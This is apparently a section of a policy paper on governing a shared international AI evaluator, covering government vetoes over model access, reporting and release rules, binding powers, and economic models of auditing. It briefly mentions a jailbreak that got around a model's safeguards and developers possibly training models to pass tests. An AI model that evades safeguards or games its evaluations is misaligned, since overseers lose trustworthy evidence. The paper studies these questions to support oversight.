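A developer's home government can in effect veto testing, even if the board's rules give it no veto. Suppose that eleven of an evaluator's twelve members vote to test a new model, and the twelfth, the developer's home government, votes against. The home government can still order the developer not to share the model, and the developer will almost certainly obey because its offices and staff are subject to that government's courts. The other eleven members cannot overrule the order, since their vote binds only the evaluator and not the company.

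Other governments have some power over a company that wants to sell in their countries. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But if the US government forbade what the Commission demanded, the company would have to break one government's law or keep the model out of Europe. If the company kept it out, the Commission might never learn how dangerous the model was.

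Many governments lack even that much power. The British institute has tested more frontier models than most, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal right to see any of them. It relies on the companies' goodwill, and the events of 2026 showed that goodwill is not enough if the home government objects.

### The June directive

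On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the US government up to 30 days before other trusted partners see them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, so other countries cannot know when it applies.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the US and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American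 export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order is well documented, but the reason for it is less so. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak in Fable, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and its account relies partly on evidence it received only verbally.

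Britain had already tested both models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also says that the institute helped to test Fable's safeguards. But the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

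The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the limits if circumstances changed.

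### The September request and the October reversal

By September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the British institute did not get to test before launch. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute, and that comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from the institute that supports part of this account, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's announcement said that the US government had ordered the restriction, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access.

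On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The evidence comes from anonymous officials. A senior American official explained the policy to Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House did not reply to either outlet. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

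The reversal also first became public through the press, when the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Reuters asked the companies and Trump's representatives for comment but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" early access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

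The minister's speech establishes that Britain had access in October, but the evidence for the request and its withdrawal comes mainly from unnamed officials and the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the request may have reached the companies earlier.

According to NDTV Profit, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and he did not promise that the access would last.

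This episode suggests another difficulty for a shared evaluator, because a home government can restore access for one ally at a time. An ally with its own arrangement then has less reason to join the others in demanding access for the shared body, and some reason to avoid annoying the government that granted it access.

### The security case for going first

There is a serious argument for the American position. A model that finds software weaknesses helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair them or to exploit them. The official who spoke to Politico said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. Giving more organisations access also increases the risk that a spy or a careless employee will leak the model. Sobhan reports that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries.

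The British results in December support part of this argument, since almost anyone could afford an attack that costs $168. But the simulated network had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, so the results don't show that the models could break into any well-defended company. Still, a government that saw such results before a model's release would have good reason to want time to repair its own systems.

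The argument for delaying access justifies a short head start better than it justifies keeping allied testers out. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it passes them to the companies to fix. If the testers get a model only after its release, criminals can look for the same gaps at the same time. Chatham House adds that limits on foreign institutes weaken the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The argument for delay is weakest when the public can already use the model, because withholding it from a government laboratory then protects very little.

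### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The home government fears leaks, while other members may fear that a powerful member will use the evaluator to spy. This happened to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 after the Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

The Commission had little equipment and few specialists of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and usually went on paying their salaries. The US lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several countries supplied intelligence about where to look. As Iraq became better at hiding things, the Commission began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out how officials moved material before inspections. It needed help from national intelligence services, which could also learn things from the intercepts unrelated to banned weapons.

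In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the US had used the Commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. That March, the Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the Commission's remote monitoring system, without telling the Commission, to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. The spying doesn't explain the whole breakdown, because Iraq's government had its own reasons to obstruct inspections. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the Commission never returned.

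In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees under UN contracts, paid from Iraqi oil revenue instead of by their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, continued to accept intelligence from governments, including suggestions of places to look. He insisted that they get nothing in return beyond the official reports.

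These changes dealt with divided loyalty about as well as employment rules can. But the new body still needed governments' aircraft and tips, and the changes gave it no power over a government that refused to cooperate. Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, and they left the following March, shortly before the US-led invasion.

A shared AI evaluator would be open to the same kind of abuse. Its computers would hold working attacks, some against software that banks and ministries use every day, and an intelligence service would value these as much as the model itself. The risk is greater because some of the evaluator's staff would likely come from intelligence agencies. The British institute's roughly 100 employees include people from the country's intelligence agencies, The Star reports. Their experience is useful for testing cyberattacks, but another member might reasonably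 object to staff on loan from those agencies. It would help to hire staff on permanent contracts instead, let agencies give the evaluator intelligence but receive none from it, and log everything that testers copy.

### Which remedies survive a refusal

The most direct remedy would be a treaty that obliges each member to let the evaluator test its companies' models and to pass a law that makes the companies cooperate. Refusing access would then be a breach of the treaty rather than a policy choice. But the home government would still decide whether to enforce its own law. Before signing, it would probably also insist on an exception for national security, which the June directive cited.

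Governments could instead make testing a condition of a licence to sell, much as Macron suggested in Bridgetown. If the developer's home government refused to allow testing, the other members could still keep the model out of their markets, but the evaluator wouldn't get access to it. The condition works only if lost sales persuade the developer to lobby its government and the government to give way, which is more likely if the members together are a large market. A small country acting alone would mostly harm its own users by denying them the model.

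Testing on the developer's premises addresses the company's concerns better than the government's. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work with its internal models and systems. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each test requires. Under such an arrangement, the weights can stay on site and the testers can question the engineers who made the model, but the developer might watch the tests and train the next model to pass them. The site is also usually in the developer's home country. The June directive applied to foreign nationals inside the US, so it would have stopped a foreign tester in San Francisco as well as one in Nairobi.

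The evaluator could avoid that problem by running copies of the models in its own secure facility in another member's territory, on computers cut off from the internet. If the home government later changed its mind, it could not easily switch off a copy that was already abroad. For that reason, it would be reluctant to let the weights leave, and it could use export controls to keep them at home. A foreign facility therefore protects access to models it already holds but not to new ones, and it creates the target that the developer and its government most fear. A facility in the home country would be easier to negotiate, but the home government could easily close it.

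Vetted multinational teams are worth having for other reasons. Member governments could check testers' backgrounds to a common standard, and testers from different countries could work in pairs so that nobody handles a model alone. The body could also adopt a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state reject a proposed inspector in advance but not after it has received notice of an inspection. But vetting can't overcome a ban based on nationality. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees even though they had already passed whatever checks the company required. A team made up only of the home country's citizens might get in, but the other member governments would have little reason to trust it more than the home government's own institute.

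The last remedy is simultaneous access, which would stop members from gaining an advantage over one another. If every member got a copy or a login, leaks would be more likely, and the model would be only as secure as the member with the weakest security. It would be safer to give only the evaluator access to the model and share the results with all members at the same time. Some countries would find even that hard to accept. For sensitive reports, the UK and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels, which would exclude most members of a broad evaluator.

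Giving all members the results at the same time would not remove the home government's head start, because that government can approach the company separately. The treaty could instead limit the head start, for example by giving the evaluator access ten days after any member government gets it. If a home government received a model 30 days before release, the evaluator would then have 20 days to test it, whereas waiting for the government's full review would leave no time before release. The home government would still have some time to repair its systems, which meets the better part of the American argument, and the other members would learn something before release.

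None of these arrangements guarantees access to a new, closed model once the home government refuses. The evaluator can still test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and any copies it lawfully holds abroad. It can often test a closed model through an ordinary account after release, although the June directive blocked this for a time. When none of these options is available, members would have to deter refusal by imposing consequences for it, or rely on whatever national testing the home government allows.

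The other members could at least ask for warning. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national institutes called for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington takes similar action again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). A treaty could require a home government to notify the evaluator within a day or two of blocking a test, and to give a reason, in confidence if necessary. The other members would then know that nobody outside the model's home country had checked it, although they still wouldn't know what it could do.

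## How findings are reported and who acts on them

After the evaluator has tested a model, the developer and its home government can still influence what everyone else learns from the test. So can the evaluator's director and any member that would rather not have to respond to the findings.

In another invented case, the evaluator runs a cyber test 20 times on a new model, and the model takes control of a simulated company network in 14 runs. The testers draft a report, the developer comments on it, and colleagues review it. The evaluator then sends the final report to governments and publishes a version of it. The governments decide what to do.

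### From draft to decision

The developer should see the draft report early because testers can make mistakes, such as testing an old version of the model or setting up the network wrongly. But the developer can then delay the report by asking for more time, soften it by disputing its wording, or keep the main result out by calling it a trade secret. The evaluator could allow ten days for comments on facts and confidential details, then issue the report whether or not the developer has responded.

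The history of METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, shows how much reporting terms can vary. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were done under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more access and more editorial independence. METR still wrote each company a private report first, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to its summary, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Even if METR kept full control of its conclusions, a company could weaken them by withholding evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

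Three days after the IAEA reported on Iran's nuclear programme in May 2025, Iran's Permanent Mission sent a rebuttal, which the agency circulated to every member as a separate document (Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2025). A shared evaluator could treat a developer's objections the same way, so that governments can read them without the developer editing the findings.

During internal review, colleagues who did not run the test check the scoring and whether the conclusions follow from it. The director then signs the report. A director who wants a second term might delay the report until the model has launched by ordering further checks, or change "took control in most runs" to "may take control under some conditions". The evaluator could make this harder by agreeing on the wording of each possible conclusion before the test and letting testers attach a dissent that the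 director can't remove.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that verification organizations record their questions and methods before testing and justify any later change. These organizations would be licensed expert bodies, mostly private, that check AI systems for companies and regulators.

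The home government might ask to see the report a week before other governments, or insist that a detail its officials supplied is secret. The evaluator can limit the first problem by sending the report to every entitled government at the same time. Any government can also file the report and not act on it, so the founding text could require each member to reply within 30 days and explain what action, if any, it will take.

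### Three rules for release

Governments may disagree most about publication. Suppose the evaluator has four member governments, and the home government objects to publishing the cyber report while the other three want it published. The table shows what would happen under three rules, including two versions of the rule that requires the board to approve publication.

| Release rule | What happens | What the home government needs to keep the report secret |
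|---|---|---|
| The board must approve unanimously | The report stays secret | Its own vote |
| The board must approve by three votes of four | The evaluator publishes | One other member to abstain or vote against |
| The board may block by three votes of four | The evaluator publishes | Two other members to vote with it |
| Release is automatic on a fixed date | The evaluator publishes | No vote can help, so it must act earlier |

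The difference between the two middle rows matters most when a government would rather abstain. The home government might persuade one of the three to abstain by offering early access to its own companies' next model. That abstention is enough to keep the report secret if publication needs three votes, but it changes nothing if blocking needs three. A chair can also keep a report secret by leaving it off the agenda when the board must approve publication, whereas under a blocking rule the objectors have to win a vote before the deadline.

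Automatic release removes the vote but moves the pressure to earlier stages, where the developer can dispute the draft and the home government can threaten to refuse access next time. It could also help criminals if the report reveals a way around the model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw.

The best compromise is probably to publish a few facts automatically, such as the model's name and version and whether the evaluator completed the test, and to let a three-quarters majority of the board block the rest of the report for 30 days at a time. Each extension would need a new vote, so the board could allow time for repairs but could not keep the report blocked through inaction.

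### Who sees what

Under tiered disclosure, the evaluator writes several versions of the report and gives each group of readers the one it can use safely. In the cyber case, officials with security clearance would get the full findings, including how the attacks worked. All members would get a summary with the model's name, the score of 14 out of 20, the kinds of network at risk and advice on protecting them. The public would get the non-sensitive results and the limits of the test.

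Kalkar and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for their verification organisations. The right-hand column adapts it to a shared evaluator.

| Recipient in the 2026 paper | What the recipient gets | Nearest equivalent for a shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment, and the body that licenses and oversees the evaluators | The full report and record | The developer and cleared officials |
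| A regulator or court, if the company must correct something | The full report and record, under the same security rules | Authorities that can order a delay or a repair |
| An arbitrator or expert panel in a dispute | The parts relevant to the dispute | An appeals panel |
| A business that uses the model | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets | A ministry, bank or hospital that uses the model |
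| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations | National institutes that develop tests |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits | The same |

This scheme handles trade secrets well, but governments whose policymakers get only anonymous, combined findings would not learn which model had broken into the network. A shared evaluator therefore needs the summary for all members, and the paper has no real equivalent of it. The scheme is also untested, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies it relies on do not yet exist or lack the necessary mandate.

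Even a confidential summary may leak. After the June 2025 war, the Associated Press saw a restricted IAEA report on Iran that the agency had circulated to its members, as Newsday reported. The evaluator should expect similar leaks and leave functional attack code out of every version of its reports. Cleared officials could inspect the code on the evaluator's premises without taking a copy.

Tiers also let the evaluator soften its findings. The full report might describe a serious danger while the public version mentions "areas for improvement". A rule that every version must carry the same main conclusion would help, because cleared officials from several countries could compare the versions. Somebody also has to decide what counts as sensitive, which the Paris signatories' promise to publish non-sensitive findings also requires. The evaluator's security staff are a better choice than the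 developer or its home government, either of which could use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

### The IAEA's findings on Iran

Other testers can check a technical finding, such as "the model took control in 14 of 20 runs", by repeating the test. Whether the company should release the model is a political judgement, because it depends on how much risk people will accept and who would suffer from a delay. The IAEA divides these tasks between its staff, who inspect and report, and its Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations.

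In November 2024, the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of undeclared nuclear material in Iran by spring 2025 at the latest. The staff delivered it on 31 May as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), and Director General Rafael Grossi presented the results to the Board on 9 June. According to the text of his statement (IAEA, 2025), inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. Grossi concluded that the sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He also said the agency could not give assurance that Iran's current programme was exclusively peaceful, which is weaker than a finding that Iran was building a weapon.

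On 12 June, 19 Board members voted for a resolution declaring Iran in non-compliance, three voted against it and 11 abstained (UN Geneva, 2025). DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it and that two members did not vote. The resolution passed easily because abstentions did not count. It would have failed if it had needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes.

The staff's findings remained separate from the Board's judgement, but the governments chose the question and the deadline, and later decided what to publish. The IAEA resolution made Grossi's reports on the matter public, an example of release by board approval. It also deferred the decision on when to send a required report to the UN Security Council.

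That report took almost 15 months. In June 2026 the Board expressed regret that Iran had done nothing for a year to remedy its non-compliance, but said only that it stood ready to address the report's timing. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. One member could not vote because it owed the agency money (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Reporting Iran required a separate resolution (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

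On the day of the 2025 vote, Iran said it had "no choice but to respond" and announced a new enrichment facility, as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the US soon joined. The timing does not prove that the vote caused the attack, and UN Geneva's report on the vote already mentioned rumours of an Israeli attack. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November 2025 the Board passed another critical resolution, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

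The Security Council will probably not act on the IAEA's 2026 report on Iran, since Russia and China can veto any measure. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the Council responded to a similar report with demands and then sanctions. Iran, Russia and China also complained that the Board was politicising a technical matter, but their objection to the vote does not explain the uranium particles. An AI evaluator that keeps its scores separate from its members' decisions could similarly respond that objections to a decision do not refute the scores, although governments could still ignore the scores.

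### Whether the evaluator should have power to stop a release

Findings can be advisory, which means they inform governments and leave any action to them, or binding, which means somebody is obliged to act, for example by delaying a release until the developer has repaired a flaw. Speed is a good reason to make some findings binding. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, so a body that took 15 months to refer a case would be several models behind.

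The other good reason is that a home government does not bear the whole cost of a mistake. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost its economy 50 million euros, while an attack using the model would cost each of the four members 100 million. If the delay would prevent the attack, the home government gains from it only when the chance of an attack is above 50%. The four together would lose 400 million in an attack, so they gain from the delay whenever the chance is above 12.5%. If the chance is between 12.5% and 50%, a home government that counts only its own losses would allow a release that the group would be better off delaying.

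The other three would not decide well on their own either. The delay costs them nothing, so they would want it even if the chance of an attack were 1%. In that case, the delay would save the group an expected 4 million euros but cost 50 million. The evaluator's staff might make the same mistake, because people would blame them for an attack but seldom for a needless delay.

Some national regulators have binding powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and gives its top rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's work on medical devices. The agency can recall a device, require a new label or withdraw permission to sell. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. However, the ratings are one person's, and most of the devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still understand. The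 agency can also rely on American law to enforce its orders, whereas a shared evaluator would have to ask a company's home government to enforce an order against that company.

A preset trigger would limit the evaluator's discretion. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over military uses of AI research that would have such a trigger, along with collective decisions and a right of appeal. The paper's simple model assumes that everyone obeys, so it is little help in judging whether a veto would work.

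The trigger for action would be hard to write. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the US government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Testers can count successful attacks, but they can't calculate a death toll from the score, so someone would still have to judge whether the threshold had been met.

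The strongest argument against binding power is probably that it would reduce access. Most developers cooperate voluntarily, and they would show less to testers who could stop a launch. Iran's reactions suggest how an inspected party may behave when findings have consequences, though a state at war is an extreme comparison. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to provide "evidence, not verdicts" and to leave the consequences to regulators and courts.

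For now, it seems wiser to let governments, rather than the evaluation body, act on findings, provided they have to respond to serious ones. If a model's score passed an agreed level, the government of the developer's country could have ten days to delay the release or explain in writing to the other members why it won't. The other members could then warn their banks or restrict the model in their own countries.

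### False alarms, missed dangers and appeals

An evaluator that alerts governments after 5 successful attacks in 20 runs will miss fewer dangerous models than one that waits for 15, but it will raise more false alarms. A false alarm can cost a developer sales and make governments slower to believe the next warning. Missing a danger may be worse than not testing if a hospital relies on the model because of a reassuring report.

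Part of the remedy is for testers to claim only what their evidence supports. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. They would also limit each finding to the version and conditions that the evaluator tested. If new evidence overturns a finding, the evaluator should send the correction to everyone who received the original.

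The appeals process begins with the company, which can repair the problem or dispute the finding. The evaluator tests any repair and checks whether it has caused new faults. Technical disputes go to a panel of experts who took no part in the original evaluation, and any point the panel can't settle stays visible in the record. Disputes over access go to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.

A shared evaluator would have to let governments appeal as well, because a developer has no reason to challenge a report that missed a danger. Appeals would also need strict deadlines. A company could release a newer model before a three-month appeal ended, so governments should get the disputed report immediately, with a note that an appeal is under way. Publication could wait two weeks for the appeal panel to rule.

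National courts are unlikely to provide much of a remedy, because international bodies are usually immune from lawsuits there. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a US discussion draft from June 2026, would give private evaluators similar protection, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would stop a rich company from silencing testers with the threat of a lawsuit, but it would also protect careless testers. The international body's founding treaty could keep its immunity but let a claims panel award limited compensation for gross negligence, paid from the body's budget. A government that delayed a model, or allowed its release despite a warning, would answer for that decision under its own law.

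## Why several overseers can check an evaluator too little or too much

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody complains about. If a shared evaluator charged its members for three weeks of testing when one would have been enough, no developer would object. To find out, the governments would have to audit the evaluator's accounts, logs and working methods.

An audit takes money and skilled people, and every member government benefits from it, whoever pays. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to order one. If the governments split the bill, each may instead have a reason to order audits that cost more than they are worth. The evidence about which problem to expect comes from economic models and American politics, not from AI evaluation.

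### Two governments that want the same thing

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, built a model with the US Congress in mind, where several committees oversee the same agency. In the model, two principals both want an agent to carry out a project at low cost. For a shared evaluator, the principals would be two governments that want the same test done cheaply.

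The bill for a project is D = θ − ξ, where θ is what the project would cost if the evaluator made no effort to save money, and ξ is the evaluator's effort to reduce that cost. The evaluator knows both θ and ξ, but the governments see only the bill. If the evaluator charges 3 million euros for a cyber test, the governments can't tell whether such tests are expensive or the evaluator made little effort to save money.

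The game then runs in this order:

1. Each government decides whether to buy an audit at cost C, without knowing what the other will do.
2. An audit reveals θ with probability π. Otherwise it reveals nothing.
3. Whatever one government learns leaks to the other in full.
4. Each government separately offers the agent rewards or penalties that depend on the bill. Gailmard has in mind favours and public embarrassment as well as money.
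5. The agent decides how hard to work.

An audit is valuable because it lets the governments ask for the right amount of effort. In Gailmard's model, the agent works until e′(ξ) = s₁ + s₂ − m(F/f)e″(ξ). The left side is the added burden on the agent of a little more effort, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the bill that the two governments pay. The last term reduces effort when the agent has private information about θ, the job's underlying cost. F is the probability that this cost is θ or less, and f is the density at θ. The multiplier m is 0 if an audit has revealed θ, 1 if the governments are uninformed but act as one, and 2 if they are uninformed and reward the agent separately.

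Governments that don't know how much a job costs the evaluator accept less effort on expensive jobs, so that an evaluator with a cheap job gains less by pretending it is expensive. When the governments act separately, each ignores the harm this does to the others, and the evaluator works even less. A successful audit removes both losses by revealing the job's true cost.

Suppose an audit always succeeds and its result is worth 10 to each of two governments. If the audit costs 6, one government buys it and the other reads the result for free, which is efficient because a repeat would teach them nothing. If it costs 12, neither buys it, although the result is worth 20 to them together. If it costs 25, neither buys it, which is efficient because the audit costs more than that combined value.

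Two identical governments audit too little only when the cost of an audit, C, falls in a middle range. Let X be each government's gain from an audit and Z any private benefit to the one that pays for it, such as good publicity. If C is above X + Z, neither government will pay for an audit, even though one is still worth having for the two together as long as C is below 2X + Z.

The governments in this model always agree about what the agent should do, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the evaluator's work. This problem is different from deadlock, where a board can't agree on an instruction.

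### How better audits can make matters worse

Gailmard found that making audits more likely to succeed can reduce the governments' combined welfare. Suppose learning θ is still worth 10 to each of two governments, an audit costs 2, and there is no private benefit. A second audit helps only if it succeeds and the first fails, so it is worth 10π(1 − π) to the government that pays for it, where π is the probability that an audit succeeds.

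| Chance that an audit succeeds | Value of a second audit to its buyer | Audits that take place | Combined gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | Two | 14.2 |
| 75% | About 1.9 | One | 13.0 |
| 81% | About 1.5 | One | 14.2 |

When each audit has a 70% chance of success, both governments audit, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. At 75%, a second audit costs more than it is worth to either government alone, so only one government audits and the chance of success falls to 75%. The second audit would still be worth 3.75 to the two together. The governments do as well as they did at 70% only once the success rate reaches 81%.

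Gailmard also proved that a higher success rate widens the range of audit costs at which the governments do too little, because each ignores a larger benefit to the other. The range also widens when oversight becomes a larger part of the overseers' work, as it would if each government set up a special unit to watch the evaluator. He cites suggestive evidence from Congress, where the committees that specialised in oversight had the least developed information networks.

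This does not make poor audits preferable, because the loss occurs over a limited range and a good enough audit makes up for it. But a government that funds better audit software for everyone should check whether the others then stop auditing.

The model also leaves a good deal out. Gailmard assumes that auditors are honest, and his audits reveal only what the work should have cost. They don't show whether a test result was right, though other testers can check that by repeating the test. He also assumes that governments find the most efficient equilibrium available, where an equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. When an audit costs 6 and is worth 10 to each government, he assumes that exactly one will buy it, but real governments would first have to work out which one.

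### The volunteer's dilemma

A simpler model shows what can happen when they don't work it out. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that Andreas Diekmann introduced, one volunteer is enough to help everybody, but everybody would rather someone else did it. Suppose n governments decide at the same time whether to carry out an audit that always succeeds. To use invented numbers, one audit is worth 10 to every government, including the one that carries it out, but that government also loses 6 by doing so.

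If the governments have agreed that Canada will audit, Canada should do so, because it gains 4 by auditing and nothing if nobody audits. But any other member could audit instead, and each would rather wait while another does it. Without an agreement, identical governments have no obvious way to choose who audits.

The other possibility is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each government chooses at random whether to audit or wait, and all wait with the same probability q. A government that audits gets 10 − 6 = 4 for certain. A government that waits gets 10 unless the other n − 1 governments all wait too, so its expected gain is 10(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

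The governments will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

4 = 10(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = 6/10 and q = (6/10)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody audits when all n governments wait, which happens with probability qⁿ = (6/10)^(n/(n−1)). That is 36% with two governments, about 51% with four, and about 57% with twelve. The probability approaches 60% as the group grows, because each government becomes more likely to wait. For any one government, the chance that at least one of the others audits stays at 40%, whatever the size of the group.

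Four governments would expect to gain 4 each, or 16 in total. If exactly one of them audited, the total would be 40 − 6 = 34.

Splitting the cost equally among the four governments makes the audit worthwhile for all of them. Each pays 1.5 and gains a net 8.5, for a total of 34 again. But a government that could skip its payment and still see the result would be better off by 1.5, so the rule for splitting the cost has to be binding. One way to make it binding is to cancel the audit unless all four pay, because a government that refused would then lose 10 to save 1.5.

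If governments asked for volunteers and chose one at random, the job might still go undone. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that the chance of nobody volunteering rises with the size of the group, even when only one volunteer has to do the job. The job also might not fall to the government best placed to do it. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, studied players who revise their choices over time and for whom volunteering is not equally burdensome. They found that the eventual volunteer need not be the player with the lightest burden.

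The remedy differs between the two models. At a price of 6, a single government has enough reason to audit, so the members only need to agree on which one will do it. At a price of 12, no government has enough reason to audit, so naming one won't help unless the others contribute or do something for it in return.

### When sharing leads to too many checks

Governments that share the cost of checking can make the opposite mistake. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) studies two financiers who each fund half of an entrepreneur's project. Only the entrepreneur sees the profit, so he can understate it and keep the difference. The financiers can demand payments from him, and can also spend money on monitoring, such as auditors and lawyers, to prove part of the profit and recover it.

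If the two financiers make monitoring efforts p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, they can prove a fraction q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ of the profit. Two efforts of 0.5 can therefore prove only 75% of it, because some of the work overlaps.

Khalil and his co-authors start from financiers who act as one. They monitor until the cost of a little more equals (1 − F)/f, which measures how much more they can collect from entrepreneurs with higher profits by making it harder to understate them. (F and f now describe the distribution of profits.)

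If the financiers coordinate their monitoring or share one monitor, but each still negotiates payments with the entrepreneur separately, they monitor until the marginal cost of monitoring equals 2(1 − F)/f. This is more monitoring than they would choose if they acted as a single financier, and it leaves them and the entrepreneur worse off.

Each financier pays only half the cost of monitoring, which encourages too much of it, but also gets only half the money it recovers, which should discourage it. When reported profits are low, the financiers monitor more closely and ask for smaller payments. One financier can therefore steer the entrepreneur towards more monitoring to make the profit look lower to the other, who then asks for less and leaves more for the first to collect. This gain exactly offsets the half of the recovered money that goes to the other financier, so only the incentive to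 monitor too much remains.

If the financiers can't observe each other's efforts, each relies on the other to monitor. They monitor less than they do with a shared monitor, and above a certain level of profit they don't monitor at all. The model has many equilibria because a financier who expects little effort from the other also puts in little. Under a mild condition on how profits vary, some of these equilibria involve less monitoring at every profit below the maximum than united financiers would choose. No equilibrium involves more monitoring at every such profit.

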